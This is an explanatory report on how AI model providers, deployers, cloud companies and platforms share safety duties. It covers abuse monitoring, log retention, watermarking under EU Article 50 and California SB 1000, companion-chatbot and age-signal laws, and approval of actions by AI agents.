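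A plastic bunny from another company, Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests. OpenAI had been investigating whether Alilo used its API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. So a provider that knows a product's name may still not know right away whether it is supplying the model.

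OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly after the consumer group PIRG published its report. The suspension gave FoloToy a good reason to fix the toy, though bad publicity may have mattered as much, since FoloToy said it had halted sales because of the report. But families already had the bear at home, and the timing suggests that OpenAI acted on PIRG's report rather than on its own monitoring.

That monitoring was difficult because an adult may legitimately ask a chatbot about sexual role play. Kumma's answers were wrong because they came from a children's toy. OpenAI received a description of the toy with every request if FoloToy's standing instructions included one. Otherwise, the text of a conversation might not have revealed that the product was a children's toy. A provider could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking new customers whether they are building for children and then testing the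 products of those who say yes. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of them.

US senators also cited the toys in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in March. In November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children until independent tests show they are safe. Marketplaces cannot monitor what a toy says, but they can check whether the seller recommends it for three-year-olds.

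### Keeping logs and keeping secrets

To detect abuse that unfolds over weeks, a provider has to keep what its customers send. This includes medical notes, unreleased software and drafts of legal advice, and many customers want the provider to keep none of it.

Ansari describes the terms that the large companies offered in May 2026. OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Customers with OpenAI's approval could use "Modified Abuse Monitoring", which leaves their content out of those logs, or "Zero Data Retention", which also prevents the API from storing answers for later use. Google's cloud service had a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for certain models that can help both attackers and defenders, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

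A provider that keeps no text can still run classifiers on each request and block it as it arrives. But if a parent later complains about something a toy said, the provider can't check what the toy said. Ordinary logs partly share this weakness, because if someone spreads a project evenly over three months, a 30-day log never holds more than about a third of it.

One compromise is to log each flag's time and category and delete the text. A reviewer could then see that an account keeps setting off the biology filter, but not whether the customer is growing a pathogen or asking about blood tests. When nearly all flags are mistakes, the reviewer needs the text to tell the difference. Another compromise is to keep the text of only the exchanges that a classifier flags. That protects most conversations, but a toxicology laboratory would have far more of its work on file than a shoe shop.

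A provider can also investigate a customer before agreeing to keep no logs. A hospital that needs confidentiality can show who it is and how it supervises its staff, so the provider has less need to monitor its use later. Such checks work better for a hospital than for a start-up with no history, and they do nothing about an employee who misuses the hospital's account.

Ansari points out that monitoring API requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. The people with the most at stake may have no contract with the provider. A patient who describes symptoms to a clinic's chatbot deals only with the clinic, so the clinic has to find out who will keep that information and for how long, and tell the patient.

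### When another company holds the account

If the clinic buys the model through a cloud company, the cloud company usually holds the account and many of the records. Amazon's cloud service, for example, identifies customers and keeps audit logs with its own systems. Google's can log requests to other companies' models and the models' responses, but according to Ansari those logs go into a database the customer owns. The business under investigation may therefore own the fullest record of a conversation.

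Split records also weaken suspension. Closing a deployer's direct account does not automatically close its account with a cloud company that sells the same model. For that, the provider and the cloud company have to share the names of customers they have cut off and recognise the deployer if it uses a different name.

Resellers make this even harder. Suppose a software firm buys API access and uses it to run chatbots for 300 small businesses under its own account. If one of those businesses is running a scam, the provider may see suspicious traffic from the firm's account, but without end-user identifiers it can't tell which business is responsible. It must either rely on the firm to find the culprit or cut off all 300.

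Card networks face the same problem with merchants they have no contract with, so they hold the acquirer responsible for each one. A model provider could similarly require resellers to check their clients, attach a separate code to each client's requests and cut off a client when told to. As with acquirers, this works only if the reseller stands to lose more from a bad client than it earns.

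## Marking AI-generated content at the source

Suspending a customer's account stops new output, but images already made keep circulating. If an image carries a mark, someone who comes across it months later can still find out that an AI system made it. A model provider can add such a mark for every app that uses its model. But other companies handle the image afterwards, and any of them can lose the mark.

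### From the model to the social network

Suppose a travel agency is advertising a real hotel. An employee asks a design app for a photo of the hotel with a sandy beach in front of it. The app's maker gets its images from a model provider through an API.

1. The provider's model generates the picture. The provider can work an invisible watermark into it, a pattern of tiny changes that software can detect but people can't see.
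2. The app saves the picture as a file and can attach metadata, in this case a record stating that an AI system made it. The app's maker signs the record digitally, so software can detect any later change to it.
3. Either company can store a fingerprint of the picture, a short code calculated from its contents, and compare it with the codes of pictures that people ask about later.
4. The agency crops the picture, adds a logo in another program and exports a new file. That program may keep the metadata, overwrite it or drop it.
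5. The agency posts the picture on a social network, which compresses it. The network can read the marks and show a label, or it can discard the metadata.
6. A user takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend. The screenshot has none of the original metadata, but the watermark may survive.

| Mark | Who can apply it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Whoever writes the file, usually the app's maker | Screenshots, new file formats, and programs or websites that drop it |
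| Invisible watermark | The model provider during generation, or either company afterwards | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack |
| Fingerprint or log | Whoever generates the picture | Nobody can strip it from the picture, but heavy editing can prevent a match, and the company may delete its records |

The model provider is best placed to add the watermark, because one system can mark the pictures from every app that uses the model. The app's maker is better placed to add metadata, because if the provider signs a record and the app then builds a new file, the record may disappear before the agency sees the picture.

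Text is harder to mark. Words copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so the only option is a watermark, in which the model favours some words over equally good alternatives in a pattern that a detector recognises. A short passage contains too few word choices for the detector to find the pattern reliably.

### What the marks have to survive

The most detailed standard for these marks is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the EU's marking rules. According to the Code, no single technique is good enough for images, audio or video that might end up online, so signatories must generally use both signed metadata and a watermark. Text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs only a watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional.

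Together, the marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Companies must also test how well the marks resist attempts to remove them or copy them onto other content.

The Code calls for "low error rates" but gives no figure. When the Commission published it in June 2026, there was no recognised benchmark for marking, so for now each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks and industry practice. A company may invite independent experts but doesn't have to. Two companies can run quite different tests and both report that their watermarks are robust, and a buyer has no common score for comparing them.

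Legislative staff in California were less confident about watermarks. In their analysis of a 2026 bill, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), they warned that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. They gave no test results, and watermarks differ, so we can infer little from the analysis about any particular product.

The same analysis describes how someone can fake a mark by passing a real photo through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the system's watermark. A politician photographed taking a bribe could use the marked copy to claim that the picture was fake. Making watermarks harder to remove does not prevent this, and may make the false mark more convincing.

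A missing mark is also weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of the 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-generated. Tools that add marks made 240 of them, and 180 of those marks survive. The site then has 820 unmarked pictures, of which 120, or about one in seven, are AI-generated. If every mark survived, 60 of the 760 unmarked pictures would be AI-generated, or about one in thirteen. Those 60 come from tools that never add a mark, so more durable marks would not help identify them.

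### Finding the right detector

A watermark is useful only to someone who has the matching detector, and different watermarks usually need different detectors. A viewer who suspects the hotel picture but doesn't know which system made it may have to try several. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a Meta research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI. If the result is negative, the image could still have come from any other generator.

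The Code requires companies to offer detection for free, though a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive tool. By February 2, 2027, companies that have signed the Code must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could build a shared detection service or add a public signal to each picture that indicates which detector to use.

Some companies already share marking technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on SynthID, its watermarking system. Google also supports C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata. If many generators use the same watermark, viewers need fewer detectors, but anyone who learns to defeat that watermark can defeat it everywhere.

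When all the marks are gone, software can still look for traces that the generating process itself leaves in a picture. The Code's drafters did not consider this kind of detection mature enough to satisfy the law, and made it optional.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes different companies responsible for the invisible mark and the visible label. The design app's maker deploys somebody else's model, but under the Act it is the "provider" of an AI system because it puts the app on the market. The travel agency is the "deployer" because it uses the app for business.

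Article 50(2) requires the app's maker to ensure that software can detect the app's output as AI-generated. The duty covers images, audio, video and text. It does not apply when the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input.

Article 50(4) requires the travel agency to tell viewers if the picture is a deepfake. *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the term covers pictures, audio and video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and could pass as authentic. A realistic photo of a real hotel beside an imaginary beach very probably qualifies. The agency can comply by putting a free EU icon with the letters "AI" on the picture.

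Businesses must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Artistic and satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, such as a line in the closing credits.

Article 50 does not require private individuals to label anything. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) approved in July 2026, someone who makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card has no duty to disclose them, and neither does someone who posts deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. The maker of the AI system must still mark the pictures. For much of what people see online, the invisible mark may therefore be the only disclosure that Article 50 guarantees.

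The company that trained the underlying model has no duty under Article 50 if it supplies only the model. The guidelines encourage such companies to add marks because this makes compliance easier for everyone who builds on the model. Open-source AI systems must comply, but an open-source model that is not a complete system is exempt.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

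### How the Code stopped binding model providers

The Code's drafters first tried to place the marking duty at the model level. The draft of December 17, 2025, expected companies to build marking into their generative models before putting them on the market, according to the summary in *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (Fishley, 2026). The Code was always voluntary, so this would have bound only the model providers that signed it.

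A second draft followed on March 5, 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported that the draft reduced model providers' obligations, while Conventus Law read it as still requiring providers that signed to mark content at the model. Both could be right if the drafters softened the duty without removing it.

The final version of June 10 only encourages model providers to add watermarks, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls this a significant change and points out that it matches Article 50, which covers only AI systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page states that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. A firm duty on companies that Article 50 leaves out would have been hard to reconcile with that statement.

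An app's maker can still use the model provider's watermark and rely on the provider's test results instead of repeating the tests. But the maker remains responsible if the marks don't meet the legal standard. A two-person company that gets its images through an API can do little to judge a watermark and can't change how the model produces it.

The retreat may make little difference with the largest suppliers. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the section for providers. A company that needs marking for its own image app can also offer it to API customers at little extra cost. The gap is more serious when a company sells a model but has no app of its own. Article 50 does not require that company to help, so each of its customers must add marks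 itself or pay a specialist.

Another part of the AI Act may fill some of the gap by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines say their measures can include marking content at the model level.

### European and Californian dates

California has its own marking law, and some of its rules began on the same day as Article 50.

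| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU marking for newly released systems, EU labels for deepfakes and certain texts, and California's first marking rules |
| September 30, 2026 | California's revised rules for AI providers and their licensees |
| December 2, 2026 | EU marking for systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| January 1, 2027 | California's rules for model-hosting sites and large platforms |
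| February 2, 2027 | Connected watermark detectors under the EU Code |
| January 1, 2028 | California's rules for new cameras, phones and voice recorders |

The EU's four-month extension applied only to the invisible marking of content made by existing systems. A business that published a deepfake in September 2026 had to label it even if the tool that made it was several years old.

### From SB 942 to SB 1000

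The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) requires a latent disclosure in AI-generated images, audio and video, but does not cover text. This machine-readable mark contains the names of the provider and the AI system, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

The original law covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A provider that licensed a system to another business had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the mark. If the provider learned that the licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

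A second law, AB 853, postponed the start from January to August 2026. The 96-hour rule was then in force for less than two months before SB 1000 replaced it on September 30. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so a small company with a public image generator now has to add marks too. Providers also no longer have to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected to losing this option because a visible label is the easiest way for people to find out where a picture came from.

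An early version of SB 1000 would have shortened the deadline for revoking a licence to 48 hours, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law gives the provider 72 hours to either end the licensee's access or send a notice.

### A licensee that removes the mark

Suppose a photo-editing company licenses an image generator and runs it on its own servers. Its customers dislike seeing their pictures labelled on other websites, so it turns off the mark. Under SB 1000, events might go like this:

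- **March 1, 2027:** The licensee turns off the mark. The provider doesn't know, and the law does not require it to check.
- **Monday, April 12, 9 a.m.:** A journalist has sent the provider some unmarked pictures, and the provider's engineers confirm what the licensee did. The provider now has 72 hours.
- **Thursday, April 15, 9 a.m.:** The provider must by now have ended the licensee's access or sent a notice. It sends the notice at the last minute. The notice says that the licensee is breaking the law and that the provider must report it to the state's Attorney General if it doesn't put things right.
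- **Monday, April 19, 9 a.m.:** The licensee's 96 hours run out. It must have restored the mark or stopped using the system, including any copies, and told the provider which it did.
- **After April 19:** If the licensee hasn't replied, or admits that it did neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. The law sets no deadline for this report.

The whole process can take seven days from the provider's discovery. Under SB 942 the provider would have had to revoke the licence by Friday, April 16. The new process is slower, but a licensee that broke the mark by accident can repair it without shutting down its service. Neither law addresses the pictures the company made in the six weeks before anyone noticed.

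The provider's duty begins only when it knows what an identifiable licensee has done. A provider that never looks may therefore never have to act, so it has little incentive to look. The Prodigy libel case raised the same worry. The effect is probably smaller here, because a provider that discovers a problem only has to send a notice and perhaps a report, and doesn't become liable for the pictures. Still, discovery will often depend on journalists, competitors or users.

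The rule also seems to miss some ways of removing a mark. It applies when a licensee modifies the AI system. A design app that receives marked pictures through an API and strips the metadata before showing them to users arguably hasn't modified the system. The app's maker may have a marking duty of its own now that the user threshold is gone, but that depends on whether a court thinks it "produces" an AI system or only uses one.

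Anyone who breaks the law can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. For AI providers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation. The law has no such provision for licensees, even though in this example the licensee left the mark off for weeks and the provider acted in time.

### Model-hosting sites and large platforms

From January 1, 2027, California will also prohibit websites from knowingly offering downloads of AI systems that don't add the required mark. This rule comes from AB 853, and the two laws signed in September 2026 left it unchanged. It will probably affect many more systems than its drafters expected, because SB 1000 extended the marking duty to systems with few users. The word "knowingly" means that a site with thousands of models doesn't have to test each one. People who download a model can also still alter their own copies.

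Large platforms get more detailed duties on the same day. The rules cover social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and services for messaging more than 100 people at once, if they had more than two million monthly users during the past year. The latest version is in AB 2713, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes. A platform must:

- detect information about where a picture, recording or video came from
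- show users whether that information identifies the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera or recorder
- let users inspect the details
- avoid knowingly removing the information, as far as is technically feasible.

AB 2713 extended the ban on removal to files that users download from the platform. It also changed one of the ways a platform can let users inspect the details. The earlier law allowed platforms to offer the whole file for download, and copyright owners worried that this would encourage piracy. A platform can now offer the details separately, in a form that people can't easily attach to another picture.

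These duties address the fifth step in the hotel picture's journey. If the metadata reaches a large social network, the network must show it and may not knowingly strip it. The EU Code only encourages platforms that sign it to preserve metadata. However, California lets platforms ignore marks that don't work with widely adopted standards, so a watermark that only its maker's software can read may never lead to a label. The network may also have nothing to show if the agency's editing program has already dropped the metadata.

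### What a mark does not establish

Viewers can learn from a label on the hotel picture that an AI system made or changed it, but not whether the hotel has a beach. The agency could use AI to remove a parked van from an accurate photo, and viewers might see the same label. It could also mislead them with a real photo of a different hotel, which would carry no AI mark. From 2028, new cameras sold in California must mark their photos by default, so the misleading picture might come with proof that a camera took it.

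Finding deception requires comparing the picture with the hotel, which the travel agency can do but the model provider can't. Complying with Article 50 also does not make a use of AI lawful, according to the Commission's guidelines.

A mark may not show how much the AI changed, either. California excludes minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and adjusting colours. The mark must indicate whether the system created or altered the content. The EU's exception for standard editing is less precise. DLA Piper's guide gives the example of software that raises a photo's resolution by adding detail it has learned from other pictures. The Code doesn't specify the point at which this becomes more than editing.

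Marks generally identify the AI system, not the person who used it. California's free checking tools must not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. This protects satirists and whistleblowers, but it also means the victim of a sexual deepfake can't use the mark to find out who made it. The AI provider may be able to identify the maker from its records, if it still has them.

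An accurate mark can give a false impression of some people's speech. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, objected that people who cannot speak because of conditions such as ALS use AI voices to say their own words. A mark would present their speech as synthetic and might reveal their disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems that are mainly assistive technology. After that, the mark must state whether the system is assistive, which addresses the concern about speech seeming synthetic but could make the mark more likely to reveal a disability.

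### Is the model the right place for the mark?

Marking is easiest to enforce at the source, because a model provider can easily check whether its own system is adding marks. A platform that later receives an unmarked picture usually can't tell whether someone removed the mark or the picture came from an old camera.

The same invisible mark suits almost every user, since it doesn't change how a picture looks or prevent anyone from making it. Assistive speech is the clearest exception. But publishers have to choose visible labels themselves, because the right label for a satirical cartoon would be inadequate on a news photo.

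Anyone who wants an unmarked picture can choose a tool that doesn't add marks or run a model at home. Marking therefore works best on ordinary users like the travel agency, who have no particular reason to avoid it, and protects much less against a determined fraudster.

The large providers have legal reasons to add marks in both Europe and California. They have less reason to make the marks very hard to remove, because customers rarely choose an image generator for its watermark and the Code sets no minimum score. Platforms have had even less reason to preserve other companies' marks, which is why California's January rules matter.

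Errors are hard to correct once a picture has spread. A provider can repair a broken watermark for future pictures, but it cannot add one to copies people have already saved. If it kept fingerprints, it can still recognise many of those copies when someone asks. When someone has falsely marked a genuine photo as AI-generated, the best remedy is the original camera file, if the photographer still has it.

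## Duties that depend on the user and the product

A provider can put the same watermark in every picture, but other safety duties depend on who is using a product and what the product is for. A rule against flirting with children, for example, requires someone to know which users are children. A request to a model provider's API often does not include that information.

### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

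A companion chatbot is an AI system that can keep up something like a friendship or romance over many conversations. Twelve US states had passed laws on such products by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

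All twelve laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whichever model it runs on. A two-person company that rents its model through an API therefore has much the same duties as a model provider with its own companion app.

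The laws cover different products. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation. Most of the other laws cover only chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship. California excludes customer-service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. A talking toy like FoloToy's bear would probably not count as a simple voice assistant if it formed a lasting bond with a child.

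Connecticut's law is the hardest for a deployer to meet alone. It bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A small company can test its own product, but the model provider has far better evidence of what the model can be made to do. California's governor vetoed a similar rule in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026).

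### California's duties, task by task

California passed its first companion-chatbot law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in October 2025. A second law, SB 1119, replaced its protections for minors in September 2026, and most of the new protections begin on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Together the two laws give deployers seven main tasks:

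| Task | What a model or API could do by default | What information it lacks | What stays with the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Answer honestly when a user asks | The chatbot's screen, photo or voice | Showing a notice that users will see |
| Break reminders | Time conversations, if each user has a code | The user's age, and time spent reading | Showing reminders and enforcing time limits |
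| Crisis referral | Flag suicidal language and suggest a hotline | Whether the words are real or fictional, and whom to contact | Writing and publishing the plan, and connecting users to help |
| Protection of minors | Follow stricter rules when told the user is a child | The user's age and the app's settings | Checking age and providing parental controls |
| Annual report | Count flagged messages | How many referrals users received | Counting referrals and filing the report |
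| Risk assessment | Supply test results for the model | The chatbot's personality, memory and design | Assessing the finished product and reducing its risks |
| Audit | Supply records about the model | Whether the deployer follows its own policies | Hiring an independent auditor and publishing a summary |

The disclosure duty applies if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human. That depends heavily on the product. The same model could power a plain chat window and a character called Ava who has a photo, a hometown and a voice, and only Ava is likely to mislead anyone. An invisible mark like the one Article 50 requires for AI images would not help, because the user has to notice the disclosure.

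Washington's law also requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whoever the user is. A model provider could do most of this for every app at once by training the model not to make that claim. But the same training might spoil a detective story in which the user has asked the model to play a human suspect, so the provider would need to allow some exceptions.

Sending break reminders requires tracking time and, in many states, knowing the user's age. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A provider could send everyone an hourly reminder instead of sorting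 users by age, though the deployer would still have to display it. Hourly reminders would meet all of these intervals but annoy some adults.

California had a three-hour reminder for known minors too, but SB 1119 deletes it. From July 2027, deployers must instead give children usage reminders and, by default, limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after enactment, so SB 1119, read on its own, seems to remove the old reminder six months before the new rules begin.

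The two-hour limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls. A child who uses apps from two companies can therefore spend four hours a day with them. A model provider that supplies both apps would not notice the combined time if each app gave the child a different user code. The phone's operating system could add up the time more easily, since it can record how long each app is open.

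SB 1119 also lists 14 things that a companion chatbot should not do with a child, and requires deployers to take reasonable measures to prevent them. A provider can discourage some of these, such as encouraging self-harm, for users of any age. Others are acceptable for adults. Some adults pay for an app because it simulates romantic interest, so the provider can't refuse this to everyone without closing a lawful business.

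The provider and the deployer can divide the work if the provider offers a stricter mode for children and the deployer turns it on for the right users. The provider would train and test the mode once, and a small company would not have to write its own rules about flattery or romance. But the deployer would still control much of what the law covers. For example, it must by default turn off push notifications and stop the chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones, and both features are usually part of the app's software.

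Starting in July 2027, each deployer must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to a crisis service. A company with a more sensitive detector will report more referrals than another company whose users are equally distressed. If many companies used the same provider's detector with the same settings, their figures would be easier to compare.

The risk assessment covers the chatbot's design, configuration and operation with child users. A deployer can use published tests of the underlying model, but if it uses only public tests of its chatbot, it must explain why it ran no other tests. A model that behaves well in short tests may behave differently as Ava, with a flirtatious personality and months of stored conversations.

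Deployers must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, or before launching their first companion chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only US law that requires both child risk assessments and independent audits for these products. A trade group had objected that the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, probably including the makers of most small companion apps. Until then, a provider's own tests may be the only expert check on the model behind their apps.

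A deployer that breaks SB 1119 can face a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if the violation is intentional. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue the deployer over many of its duties. The law imposes no separate duties on a company that only supplies the model.

Rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026 may give deployers a reason to use the safeguards their providers offer. When judging whether a company had done enough to protect minors, the state would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked. A company that turned off a good free filter might then find that decision hard to defend.

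### One sentence in three products

Suppose a user types, "I don't want to be alive any more." The best response depends on the product.

In a companion app, a user who mentions suicide may well mean it. California requires the deployer to refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The provider's API could flag the message, and the model could reply with care and mention the hotline. But 988 works only in some countries, and the API may not receive the user's location.

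If the user is a child and the deployer finds a credible and imminent threat, SB 1119 requires the deployer to take at least one of two further steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, or it can connect the child directly to a helpline. The provider doesn't know which parent to contact. If the deployer notifies a parent, it must also keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm, so it can't rely on the logs of a provider that deletes them after 30 days.

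Some users continue to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Oregon requires deployers to use clinical best practices to decide what further help to offer them. A model that receives only today's conversation can't detect that a user is in their third crisis in a week, but the app can keep that history.

**In a crisis-line training simulator**, an instructor types the sentence as an imaginary caller's opening words, and a volunteer practises responding. If the model stopped to recommend a hotline, it would interrupt the exercise. California's referral duty probably doesn't apply, because SB 243 excludes bots used only for an organisation's operations. SB 1119 also exempts organisations that offer a chatbot only to their own staff and other personnel for work.

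The volunteer may still become distressed, perhaps because the exercise resembles something in their own life. The simulator's maker can add a button that ends the scene, and the crisis line can have a supervisor nearby. A model provider can't arrange either of these through an API.

**In a novel-writing tool**, the sentence is a line of dialogue. An API that added a hotline notice to its answer could put the notice into the manuscript. But a writer may use a character to express their own feelings, and the text may not reveal this. The tool's maker can show a small support link beside the page without changing the story. California's companion law probably doesn't cover a tool that only drafts text, but it might cover one that lets writers chat with their characters for months.

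A provider could handle all three products better by sending a crisis flag separately from the model's answer and letting each deployer decide what to show. The flag should probably be on by default, because an unnecessary referral in a companion app wastes a few seconds, but a user who needs one and doesn't get it could die. A deployer could turn the flag off after describing its product to the provider. This would depend on deployers being honest, and a companion app could claim to be a tool for novelists, just as online pharmacies used false business codes to disguise what they were.

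### Age signals from the operating system

Many of these duties require the deployer to know that a user is a child. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which begins on January 1, 2027, moves part of that task to the operating system. Lawmakers passed it in 2025 as AB 1043 and amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes. On a new phone, it works like this:

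1. A parent sets up the phone and enters the child's age or birth date. The Act does not require proof.
2. The operating system converts this into one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the child downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the age range from the operating system or app store.
4. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats it as knowing the child's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This also applies when the child logs in to the developer's website from that phone.
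5. The developer must use the signal to comply with other laws, such as SB 1119.

If the developer has its own clear and convincing information that the age signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. For example, a parent might have entered a different age in the app's family settings. Nobody covered by the Act may prompt users to change their recorded age, so a companion app can't suggest that a 15-year-old change theirs to 18.

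The operating system's maker has until July 1, 2027 to offer a way to enter an age on phones set up before 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for an incorrect age signal.

The Act makes it difficult to pass the age range on to the model. A developer may not share the signal with another company for a purpose that the Act does not require. A deployer could argue that its model provider needs the age range to help it comply with SB 1119, but the text doesn't settle this. The provider also can't request the signal directly if no law requires it to. A cautious deployer might keep the signal and send only an instruction to use the stricter mode, but that instruction would also suggest that the user is a child.

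The signal describes the device's main user, so an app will treat a nine-year-old who borrows a parent's tablet as an adult unless it has better information. The Act exempts operating systems whose licences let people copy, change and redistribute them. CyberInsider (2026) reports that developers of Linux, a free operating system, had worried about how the duty would apply to them.

Children can also use some chatbots through a web browser without downloading an app. AB 1856's supporters originally wanted the bill to cover websites, according to a California Legislature analysis, but lawmakers later removed that part. The maker of a companion chatbot that exists only as a website may therefore receive no signal.

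Under SB 1119, such a company can either use an age determination under another California law or apply the child protections to everyone. The second option avoids an age check, but adult users would have a two-hour daily limit and no simulated romance. The company could lift the time limit for an adult only if it actually knew that the person was not a child.

### App-store laws and the courts

California accepts the age a parent enters. Utah and Texas require app stores to verify a user's age by commercially reasonable methods, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. Utah, Texas and Louisiana also require a parent's permission before a minor can download an app, but California does not, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*.

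Texas's law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it on First Amendment grounds on December 23, 2025 (National Law Review, *Federal Judge Enjoins Enforcement of Texas App Store Age Verification Law*, 2025). On June 4, 2026, a federal appeals court let Texas enforce the law during the state's appeal and found that Texas would probably win (Bloomberg Government, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to step in on July 6, while the lawsuits continued in the lower courts (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026).

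These rulings allow enforcement of the Texas law for now but do not finally decide whether it is constitutional. They also have little bearing on California's law, which restricts downloads much less.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also opposes California's law. Writing for EFF in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, Tsukayama (2026) argues that legislators can make the internet safer without sacrificing free speech and privacy. In July 2026, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026) welcomed the removal of websites from AB 1856 but repeated EFF's view that the original law is unconstitutional. EFF expects that law to block young people from lawful speech. The Act doesn't order developers to block anyone, but a developer that fears penalties under other laws may find it easiest to exclude everyone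 under 18.

The system has a privacy advantage over separate checks by each app. A parent enters a child's age once, and developers receive only a broad age range instead of a birth date or a copy of an ID. But even the maker of a calculator app, which has no use for a child's age, must request the signal. The Act limits what developers can do with this information, though parents will find it hard to know whether a developer complies.

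### AI agents that act for a business

With AI agents, the information the model provider lacks is often about the business rather than the user. Suppose an insurer's AI agent is about to email a claim file to an outside law firm. The provider may receive the file and the email address, but it doesn't know whether the insurer has hired that firm, whether the address belongs to the right lawyer, or whether a manager has approved the transfer.

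In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) uses cases like this to argue that model providers should limit what models can do and deployers should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Wang's other examples include an agent changing a company's live software and an agent granting a contractor temporary access during an emergency. A command that looks routine to the provider might interrupt every payment the company takes. Wang warns that giving providers the final decision would create "authority without consequence", because deployers usually have to deal with the results.

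Wang works for Ond Holdings, a Toronto company, and the paper promotes a system for businesses called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. The system attaches a record to each important action, showing which rules applied, who approved it and what happened. Wang rates deployer control as strong on five of six criteria and provider control as strong on only one, the ability to notice dangerous capabilities early. But Wang chose the criteria and gave the ratings, and two of the criteria, good records and the ability to work with different companies' software, closely match what the proposed system offers.

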